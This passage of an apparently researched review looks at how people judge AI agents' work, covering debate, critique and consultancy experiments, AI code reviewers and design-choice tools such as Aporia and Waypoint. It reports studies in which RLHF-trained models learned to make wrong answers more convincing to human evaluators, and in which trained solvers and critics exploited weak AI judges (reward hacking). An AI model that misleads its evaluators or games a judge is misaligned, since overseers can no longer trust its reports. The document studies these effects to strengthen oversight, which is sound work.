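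A business owner waits longer for results than a chess player, and the results are much harder to interpret. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They gave some of them a business mentor on WhatsApp built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave the rest a standard business guide. The mentor made no difference to business performance on average. But it improved performance by about 15% for entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well beforehand, and reduced it by about 8% for those whose businesses had been doing badly.

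The weaker entrepreneurs may have been worse at recognising which suggestions suited their business. They may also have asked about harder problems or had less money to carry out the advice. Random assignment shows that access to the mentor caused these effects, but not which of these reasons explain them.

The researchers could detect the harm only by comparing hundreds of businesses. An owner whose sales fell by 8% couldn't have known whether to blame the advice, the season or a new competitor, so she might have kept following bad advice or abandoned good advice.

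### Which mistake experts make more often

The cases differ in how soon a result arrives and how much it settles.

| Proposal | Typical wait for a result | What the result settles |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fault in code | Minutes or hours | Whether the fault exists |
| Radio chip | Minutes to simulate, months to build | Whether it meets the requirements tested |
| Game move | Hours | Who won, but not which move decided it |
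| Research idea | About 100 hours of work | Whether the method worked in one set of experiments |
| Business advice | Months | Very little for a single business |

Experts' first impressions matter least when a proposal can be tested quickly, cheaply and conclusively, as a machine-checked proof can. An engineer who doubts a strange layout can simulate it in a morning, but an investor who doubts a strange business plan has to rely on judgement for much longer and may never get a clear answer.

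For research ideas, the best evidence suggests that experts are more likely to overrate plausible AI proposals than to undervalue unfamiliar ones. Si and colleagues carried out ideas without first selecting the highly rated ones, so their experiment could have revealed either mistake. The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure after the ideas were carried out. If the first reviewers had been too hard on unusual ideas, those scores should have risen, because the reviewers had considered the AI ideas more novel.

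That conclusion may not extend to more radical proposals. All the ideas in the experiment were prompting methods, and probably none seemed as strange to the reviewers as move 37 did to Go players. The grant competition suggests that experts may penalise the most novel work, but Boudreau and colleagues couldn't tell whether the penalty was a mistake. Move 37 shows that experts can misjudge a brilliant idea, but people remember it because it worked and tend to forget strange moves that lost.

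Wrongly accepting a proposal also tends to be worse than wrongly rejecting one, as Leike argued. Someone who accepts a bad proposal may spend 100 hours on a method that doesn't work, or months running a business on bad advice. A small trial can reduce the loss if it gives a clear answer. An experienced organiser could find out within an hour whether a double-blind version of Nikos's site leaked authors' names, but couldn't tell from a single conference whether double-blind review had led to fairer decisions.

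## Whether help from other AI systems improves people's verdicts

An AI system could have searched the AI-written research ideas for problems that the expert reviewers overlooked. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not reliably judge on their own, and many of these methods use other AI systems to help the judge.

The main argument for AI helpers is that people can often confirm a fault they would never have found, so the helper can search for faults and the judge can check them. Leike put his hopes in AI-assisted judges for this reason. The help may also improve as agents do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites 2022 research by William Saunders and colleagues, who found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. More accurate verdicts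 would also help later users, because developers train models on them.

But the helper is also an AI system, and a user who can't assess the agent's work may be no better at assessing the helper's. Critique, debate and consultancy handle this problem in different ways.

### How the three methods work

In critique, an AI system reads the finished work and lists its faults. The person judging the work checks each one before deciding. A critic of Nikos's conference site might report that anyone who knows a paper's web address can download it. Nikos can test this by pasting an address into a browser where he isn't logged in. But a critic can report faults that don't exist, or miss real ones.

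Debate adds an opponent:

1. Two AI systems take opposing answers to a question, such as whether an outsider can open a paper.
2. They argue for a fixed number of turns, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. The judge picks a winner.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, one side's gain is the other's loss.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

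A long calculation shows why that might be true. Suppose two debaters agree on the starting number but disagree on the result after 1,024 steps, far more than the judge can check. The judge asks both for the value after step 512. If their answers differ, the dispute began in the first half, and if they match, it began in the second. Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, so after ten questions only one step is left, which the judge can check by hand. The debater with the wrong result has to defend a wrong step somewhere, and an honest opponent can lead the judge to it.

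Irving and his co-authors proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge able to check only short arguments could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. PSPACE includes NP and co-NP, so in theory a debate could establish that an artifact has no fault even when no short proof of that exists.

Most real arguments don't divide neatly into parts. A debater can make what theorists call an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. A judge may also prefer the more fluent speaker.

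In consultancy, a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison for debate. They usually assign the consultant's answer at random, so that it is wrong half the time and a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI system argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so a judge who always agrees is right as often as the AI system. Nikos's use of his own agent is closer to open consultancy, so a method that beats a consultant who is wrong half the time may not beat an ordinary assistant like his.

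### Early results

Irving and his co-authors tried debate on images, with debaters revealing information to a judge that could see very little. Saunders and colleagues later found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and in 2024 an OpenAI team led by Nat McAleese found that an AI critic did the same for AI-written code. Elasky and colleagues report that the critics sometimes invented problems.

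In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tested debaters who could read the text and judges who could not. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement in 2024 with AI debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. More capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right.

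Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested weak AI judges on many tasks, including some where the judge could see everything the debaters could. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from debaters passing on evidence the judge couldn't see. Having evidence pointed out could still help Nikos, who has access to all of his site's code but can't pick out the three lines that matter.

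### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Judges may need help partly because training a model on people's approval can make its solutions harder to judge, as Wentworth feared. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings to build an automatic scoring system, then trains a model to score highly on it.

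One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried one score based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on people's general preferences among chatbot responses. For code, evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This score agreed with an evaluator's verdict almost as well as two evaluators agreed with each other.

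Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs the models produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, score built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
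| Stories, general score | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. The students spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. One program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's version. The trained model's faulty programs also tended to be more tangled, so the students relied more on testing and less on reading.

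Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the experiment's code and found that the scoring model was never given the stories, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The model in training was given only the first few hundred words, which weren't enough to answer the question in more than 85% of cases. It could therefore still learn to be persuasive, but had little chance of learning to be correct.

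Chandna and colleagues repeated the story training with the general score, a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. That model had also received shortened versions of about a third of the programming problems, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, says this probably doesn't explain most of the effect on code. It also includes a reply from Wen's team, who stand by their finding. They argue that many companies also cut long inputs, and that a scorer without the story is like a person with no time to read it.

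The critique does not undermine the human results, since those evaluators did accept more wrong answers. It casts doubt on how often normal training produces such models, especially for the story task. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems. The result for code matters most to Nikos, who also relies on a few simple tests.

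### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only funded early research.

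Each participant judged only one case, first choosing the statement they believed and rating their confidence. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, a single copy argued for one of the statements.

| What participants had | Correct at first | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
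| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, then a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| A debate, then a discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 57.1% |

After Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only the gain in the plain debate experiment was statistically significant. The discussions added little, since people who talked with one another had already reached 63.0% after reading the debate.

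The low starting score of 41.3% makes the gain look larger than it probably was. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. This let them test whether debate corrected wrong beliefs more often than it upset right ones. Balancing kept the starting scores near 50%, the level of guessing, but one group still started nine points lower, probably by chance.

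The percentages match a rise from 38 correct answers to 53 among 92 people. If many of them were guessing and guessed again, their accuracy would have moved towards 50% without anyone learning anything, which could account for about half of the gain. With so few people, the final 57.6% is also not clearly above chance. The combined results of the debate and discussion experiments are more convincing, with 61.3% of answers correct after the debate, which is hard to attribute to chance with that many people.

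Carro and colleagues also grouped participants' answers after the fact and counted them as votes. Simple voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Voting should produce gains of roughly this size. If three people are each right 61.3% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 67% of the time. Weighting helps if confident people are right more often, as they were here. Among those at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were correct. A user who is unsure of a verdict could therefore ask several people, as long as they vote separately.

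AI judges gained much less. Most already knew a lot about the topics, so they started with high scores and had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. All three small open-weight models also lost accuracy, and one fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the judges were instructed to start from true or false beliefs, two models improved significantly, while others barely changed. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

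The study supports using debate to help people with unfamiliar factual questions. But the statements were short, and their authors had not asked specialists to verify them. Reading a website's code also takes more steps than choosing between two claims about supersonic flight.

### An assistant that is usually right

Carro's consultant was wrong half the time, but people normally consult AI systems because they expect them to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that an AI system was usually but not always correct, and arranged for its initial answers to be right on three out of four questions.

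In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They scored about 55% alone and 71% after talking to the AI system, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's initial answers.

Half the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both options. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants did better on the questions where the AI's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests that seeing an opposing case can stop people from deferring too readily. Showing people both arguments could be useful even without raising the average score, wherever accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

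In the second study, 106 freelancers read the AI's answer to each of 48 questions, then had about 20 minutes per question for online research. Half also received an AI-written list of things to look up. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

Specialists had reviewed the research tips for the questions the AI got wrong and thought at least one tip in each list could lead a layperson to the right answer, but the tips still didn't help. Unlike a report of a specific bug, a suggestion to "check the translation of this word" leaves people to do the research themselves, and they may misread what they find. Nikos would be in much the same position as the freelancers if a critic told him to "consider the site's security".

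Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model did alone. Some of that gain probably came from people answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This strategy works less well as models learn more, and it helps users little when they work outside their own field.

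### Debate as a training signal

Debate might improve the agents people use even if it helps people themselves only modestly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems while a weaker Gemini model judged its solutions. The judge had no answer key, as in work that nobody can easily check.

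In ordinary training, the solver earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which read each solution and argued against it. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The ordinary solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver trained with a critic reached a best accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% in training with the true answers. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

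The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room for careful explanation. The experiment used no human judges, who have other weaknesses a critic could exploit.

Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps an AI judge, using programming and logic problems and five pairs of models. The critic was free to agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Debate improved the verdicts in three pairs, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under open consultancy. It made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no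 such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them.

A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. If the same holds for people, Nikos could skip the debate, ask a second AI system for one specific objection, and spend his time testing it.

### AI reviewers of code and of instructions

Programmers already use AI critics on a large scale, and two recent benchmarks give very different pictures of how good they are.

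Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 cases in which a change to an open-source project contained a bug that someone later confirmed. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the rest someone reported it afterwards. An AI reviewer received the whole project and the change, with no hint that anything was wrong, and listed its findings in order of severity. It succeeded if the known bug was among its first five findings.

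The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5 at a high effort setting, found 79.6% of the bugs caught before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards, which the original human reviewers had missed. The best overall score rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. Scores were much lower on private code from a large company, where recognising more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

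*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested AI reviewers on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project, for example which commands to run or which folders to leave alone. The researchers collected 1,912 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to these files, then ran three AI reviewers on the same changes. The AI reviewers found 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% of the concerns.

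About a third of the concerns (648) were about something missing, such as a prerequisite the agent would need. The AI reviewers missed nearly all the concerns, including these. The best reviewer recovered 27 of the 648 (4.2%), which is no worse than its overall rate, so the study doesn't show that omissions are especially hard for AI reviewers.

Part of the contrast comes from the difference between the tasks. A reviewer can confirm a bug by tracing the code or running it, but no test can show that an instruction is unnecessary or that a file should include another rule. Those judgements depend on what the project's maintainers want, which may not be written down.

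The scoring also differed. The bug benchmark included only confirmed defects, excluded remarks about style and naming, and required finding one known bug in five attempts. The instruction-file study included every valid human concern, and counted a match only if the AI reviewer raised the same concern in the same direction. It doesn't report how many of those concerns a second human reviewer would have raised. That number might also be low, since human reviewers of the same scientific paper mostly make different points.

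Wenhao Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark that measured AI tools against human comments on ordinary code, in which individual tools recovered 20–32% of the comments. If that standard is comparable, the scoring explains much of the drop from 79.6%, and the nature of instruction files explains most of the rest. Effort also mattered, since the weakest of the three AI reviewers dismissed about a third of the changes in a few lines. Even so, authors acted on 71% of the human concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, so the human concerns were mostly not trivial.

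In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked Claude 5.5 models to accept or reject 90 code changes written by agents, rather than list findings for someone else to judge. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every effort setting, and rejected about 9% of the correct ones on average. If one change in six is wrong, a reviewer with those rates would reduce the share of wrong changes among those accepted from 17% to about 9%. The reviewers may have performed better than this, because for 32 of the 55 the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses such reviewers.

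None of these figures shows whether AI reviews improve a person's decisions, but a controlled study of expert developers, cited by Chenyang Yang and colleagues, tested this. Developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to the places the AI had flagged.

### Options that nobody proposes

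Nikos could use any of these methods to decide whether his site lets outsiders in. But they might not prompt him to think of double-blind review, because most of the experiments supplied the possible answers, so the judges never had to consider whether a better one was missing. Carro's participants chose between two statements, Recchia's chose between two options, and Wen's evaluators decided whether an output was correct.

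Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, rely on fixed options even more directly. They use specialists who can't identify the right answer but can rule out one wrong answer, as a cardiologist might rule out heart disease. For example, if an AI system avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, and the specialists are equally likely to rule out each wrong option, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The calculation requires a complete list of options, which a user who states only a goal doesn't have.

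Whether debate would reveal a missing option depends on the question being debated. If the question is whether Nikos's site controls access as he asked, the correct answer is yes, and double-blind review is irrelevant. If the question is whether he should accept the site, the debater arguing against it has a reason to mention any alternative Nikos might prefer. Two debaters could also defend rival designs, so that each gains by pointing out what the other design lacks. But if both debaters are copies of the same model, they may miss the same options.

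An experiment could test this with about 400 people who organise events. Specialists would first pick a design choice on which organisers really disagree, such as single-blind or double-blind review, and build a working site for each option. Every participant would write a one-sentence goal that leaves the choice open, and receive one of the two sites at random. They would then accept it or ask for changes, in one of five groups:

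1. no help;
2. a critic that looks for faults;
3. a critic that looks for alternatives the user might prefer;
4. a debate about whether to accept the site;
5. a debate between AI systems defending different designs.

Afterwards, participants would try both sites with invented papers, without hearing any arguments, and say which they would keep. The right decision would be to keep the assigned site if they preferred it and ask for the other if they didn't. Because the sites were assigned at random, many people would already have the one they preferred, so researchers could detect help that merely made everyone dissatisfied.

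If each group included 80 people who had received the site they didn't prefer, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of them who asked for the better option. Only some participants would receive the site they didn't prefer, so 400 people would be enough only if each judged two or three kinds of site.

Every site should also contain one ordinary bug, scored separately, to show whether a method that helps people find faults also helps them find alternatives. The researchers should record whether the helper mentioned the alternative. If it rarely did, developers would need critics that search more widely. If it usually did and people accepted the wrong site anyway, the problem would be explaining an unfamiliar alternative well enough for someone to judge it.

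## Whether showing users the design choices improves their judgement

A critic or a debate starts once there is something to judge, but the agent could have asked Nikos what kind of blind review he wanted before writing any code. Some researchers therefore want users to make the important choices themselves, before or during the work.

Much of the case for showing users the design choices is that they know things the agent doesn't. Nikos knows what his conference needs, and an agent can't work that out however well it programs. The design is also easier to change while it is still a plan than after reviewers have logged in. People recognise an option more easily than they think of one, so asking Nikos can remind him of a wish he would have forgotten to state. His answers also give him something definite to check the site against, which narrows the gulf of envisioning.

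However, many people delegate to avoid making design decisions, and some find out what they want only by trying a working version.

### Four ways to show a choice

Kasibatla and colleagues made a programming assistant called Aporia, which has the user answer questions first and then builds from the answers.

A tool can also mark the choices and assumptions in a written plan so that the user doesn't have to hunt for them. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes such a system for reviewing coding agents' plans.

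Another design shows alternatives side by side. *Probing the Design Space* (2025) presents Exploriants, which collects the outputs of several variants of a program in one view. An organiser who had never heard of double-blind review could open both versions of a site and compare them. But ten yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 sites, so a tool can show only a few choices this way. *DynEx* (2024) describes a method that takes less work because it offers structured alternatives before the tool writes any code. Its users often got suggestions they "intuitively understood but could not fully articulate".

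Finally, the agent can build one version and report afterwards what it decided. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a tool called Pail. The user can see what each choice does, but may already be attached to the first version.

### Why designers seldom kept such records

Aporia borrows a notation called Questions, Options, and Criteria, which Allan MacLean and colleagues published in 1991. The notation records each open question in a design, the possible answers, and the criteria for choosing among them. For Nikos, one question would be when reviewers can see authors' names.

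| Option | Reviewers score papers without knowing the authors | Reviewers can declare conflicts of interest at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always | No | Yes |
| Never | Yes | No, so the organisers must check |
| After scoring | Yes | No, but they can report a conflict later |

If the agent had shown Nikos this table, he could hardly have missed that single-blind review was a choice.

Systems for keeping such records often failed in practice. Felder and colleagues explain this with Jonathan Grudin's 1988 observation that collaborative tools fail when the people who do the extra work are not the ones who benefit. Designers had to stop and write down their reasons, while the people who benefited were those who read them years later. An AI agent can write the record itself, but somebody still has to read it and decide whether it is right and complete.

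### Aporia on the conference website

When Nikos types in his goal, Aporia shows him five yes-or-no questions at a time. People in early trials felt overwhelmed by more and ran out of things to do with fewer. Nikos opens the question about hiding reviewers' names from authors and finds an argument for each answer, with links to the relevant code.

He remembers double-blind review, so he clicks "yes" and adds a comment that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either. His answer goes into a list called the Decision Bank, where he can change it later. He also adds a rule that administrators can see everything, which Aporia's questions had not covered.

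For each decision, Aporia writes tests. A test for double-blind review might request a paper's page as a reviewer and confirm that the authors' names are missing. When Nikos is satisfied with the list, Aporia builds the feature and runs the tests. Because the double-blind tests come from Nikos's decision, they would fail on a single-blind site.

Aporia's question covered only half of the issue, and Nikos supplied the other half from memory. An organiser who had never heard of double-blind review would probably have clicked "yes" and received a single-blind site, along with a record of her approval and tests confirming that the site did what she had approved.

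### What 14 programmers knew about their code

Kasibatla and colleagues gave 14 programmers two open-ended tasks on the conference site, with 25 minutes for each. One was Nikos's access-control task, and the other was to suggest reviewers for each paper. Each participant did one task with Aporia and the other with Claude Code, which drafted a plan in prose. Both tools used the same model.

Afterwards, participants described the rules they thought they had built, without looking at the code or the site. The researchers split each description into single rules, such as whether reviewers can see a paper's status, and compared them with what the code did. When participants had used Aporia, an average of 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. They described about 11 rules per task, so they made roughly 0.5 mistakes per task with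 Aporia and 1.3 with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them download the paper.

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. Nine said Aporia showed them considerations they hadn't thought of. With Claude Code, seven began to doubt their designs when they had to describe the rules in the survey, and the researchers saw nothing similar with Aporia.

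This is good evidence that questions give users a more accurate picture of what the agent built, which they need to judge it. It is weaker evidence that participants chose better designs, because nobody measured whether they would have preferred something else. Some answers were also careless. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because the existing code already had one.

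Most participants made little use of the tests that either tool produced. Eleven said they didn't always engage with them, and participants usually checked the result by trying the site by hand.

### Marking assumptions in a plan

Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review agents' plans. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them, or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. One practitioner, who read at most a page, later found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another had confirmed so many requests from agents that pressing Enter had become automatic.

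Reading the plan carefully would not always have helped. One interviewee's agent proposed a design that a network restriction made impossible. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki, and nothing in the plan showed that the agent hadn't looked there.

Waypoint instructs the agent to list the assumptions in its plan and label each one as backed by evidence in the code, backed by an outside source, scheduled for testing, or simply asserted. The plan also highlights unusual decisions, with the alternatives the agent rejected, and ends each phase with checks on the finished work. The tool collapses details that only the agent needs. A developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a check, then send the plan back for revision.

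In the main study, 16 developers planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One feature was a trash folder for deleted bookmarks, and the other let people arrange bookmarks by hand. Each developer planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Agents then built all 32 accepted plans without human help.

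| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Feeling of control (1–5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' accepted requests carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

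The extra time includes waiting for the agent to revise the plan. Developers used Waypoint to ask for more of the things that affect the result, and felt more in control.

They were also more willing to let the agent proceed, yet they did no better on a three-question quiz about the code base and their plan. A quiz that short, given to only 16 people, could easily miss a modest improvement in understanding. But a tool that only made plans look more thorough could also raise confidence without improving scores.

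All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required features, but one left out planned changes to the web and mobile apps. Passing was therefore weak evidence that an agent had followed its plan, so Felder and colleagues traced 51 specific requests that developers had added to the plans. One developer asked Waypoint's agent to keep deleted bookmarks for 30 days and show how many days remained, and the finished feature did both.

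The last row of the table probably overstates how well Waypoint delivers what users want. Agents in ordinary plan mode failed to carry out seven requests. Six concerned tests, a final check, or delivering the work in stages, and the seventh concerned the internal organisation of the code. So the gap came mainly from skipped checks and process steps, not from missing features. Waypoint also told its agents to attach evidence to each check, and that instruction may have mattered more than the developers' review. The building itself took longer with Waypoint, an average of 21.7 minutes instead of 15.0, and cost $4.15 instead of $3.29.

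### More alternatives than people could read

Pail is for designing small interactive programs. One AI agent talks with the user and writes the code. A second reads the conversation and lists decisions that the first made without asking, each with a reason and two or three alternatives. The user can press a button to try an alternative.

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of a mother who wants a game to help her five-year-old read. The agent proposes having the child drag words onto pictures, but the child finds dragging difficult in other apps. The mother sees drag-and-drop in the list of decisions and changes it to tapping.

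All 11 participants in the study found at least one alternative that they had not considered and that influenced their design. This is direct evidence that a list of choices can lead users to consider more options. But the study had no comparison group, the researchers encouraged participants to use the lists, and nobody assessed whether the final designs were better.

Nearly every participant complained of too much information, and one said of the tool's questions, "I'm not gonna read it every time". People usually looked through the alternatives when they were stuck, and rarely when things seemed to be going well. Nikos thought his site was going well, so he might not have looked at them.

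Participants also made little use of the written reasons and trade-offs. They had little basis for trusting these explanations and found it easier to press the button and look at the result. This supports showing working alternatives wherever an agent can build them with little effort.

### Plans that look right

Even a user who reads a plan may approve a bad one. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of a coding system called HULA in which engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. The plans may have been good, or the engineers may have skimmed them. To find out which, researchers would need to give engineers plans with known flaws.

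He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six simulated errands, such as booking a flight or setting an alarm. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now long out of date, drafted a plan for each errand, three of them sound and three flawed. Only some participants could edit the plans.

One errand involved two currency trades. The plan put both in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. At least 80% of the participants who couldn't edit this plan trusted it to work. The flaw was partly due to the tool's limit of one action per step, although a tutorial had explained this limit. Another plan that the researchers rated as flawed still led to the right outcome 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, so people who trusted it were not clearly wrong.

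Being able to edit the plans did not make people better at telling which ones to trust. Editing helped a little with the currency trades, raising success from zero to between 10% and 13%, but on average people made all three of the sound plans worse. When the agent carried out the alarm errand unattended, it succeeded 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% after people had been able to edit that plan.

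People are also poor at picking the more useful of two plans. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people answer mathematics and trivia questions with the help of AI-written plans. For a question about where the first tsar was born, a plan might begin with finding out who the first tsar was. Participants said which of two plans they expected to help more, then worked through one chosen at random. Less than 63% of their preferences were for the plan that led to faster, more accurate answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

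Participants tended to prefer short plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted success. When they chose badly, they had often overlooked an unexpected flaw or avoided an unfamiliar method. These findings may not apply to an agent's plan for a website, because the participants were judging plans for people to follow on short puzzles. But a dislike of unfamiliar methods would also hurt users if an agent proposed a good design they had never seen.

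Approving a plan is also of limited use if the agent ignores it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the fault, reproduce it, repair it and test the repair. Agents followed it to varying degrees, and those built on GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the fault. When the plan was repeated every five steps, agents followed it more closely and repaired more bugs. They did worse with a poor plan than with none, which is another reason to worry about users who edit good plans badly.

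Those plans were general working procedures that no user had approved, so the study is weak evidence of how often agents break a user's design decisions. A separate AI system could check for such breaches. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes an AI judge that scores whether an agent's actions followed its plan. For Nikos's first site, such a judge would have found that the agent followed the plan, including the line that made reviewing single-blind.

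### When a question is worth asking

A tool that asked about everything would be as tiresome as doing the work, so it needs a rule for choosing. Let p be the chance that the user would choose differently from the agent, C the cost of a wrong choice, and I the cost of interrupting the user. The question is worth asking when

p × C > I.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that Nikos wants something other than the agent's default, and that fixing it later would take five hours. Asking first saves him one hour of fixing on average, so it is worthwhile if reading the question, answering it and getting back to work takes less than an hour. If that takes five minutes, asking saves time on average whenever the chance that he wants something else is above about 1.7%.

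C is often more than the time needed for repairs. An agent might convert the site to double-blind review in ten minutes, but that won't help with reviewers who have already seen the authors' names. If Nikos never notices the choice, he makes no repairs and runs a conference he would have liked less. Faster agents reduce repair time, but they don't reduce that loss.

The rule also assumes that the user answers carefully. If the user sometimes says "yes" carelessly to choices they would have made differently, the saving shrinks to a × p × C, where a is the share of all such choices that the user's answers reveal. Asking more questions can lower a for every question.

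Suppose Nikos's site involves five important choices, each with a 20% chance of a five-hour mistake, and 35 minor ones, each with a 5% chance of a six-minute mistake. Each question takes two minutes to answer. If the tool asks only about the five important choices and Nikos's answers reveal 90% of the mistakes, he spends ten minutes and saves 4.5 hours on average. If it asks about all 40 and his attention drops so that his answers reveal only half, he spends 80 minutes and saves about 2.6 hours. His net gain falls from 4 hours 20 minutes to about 1 hour 15 minutes, mostly because he pays less attention to the important questions.

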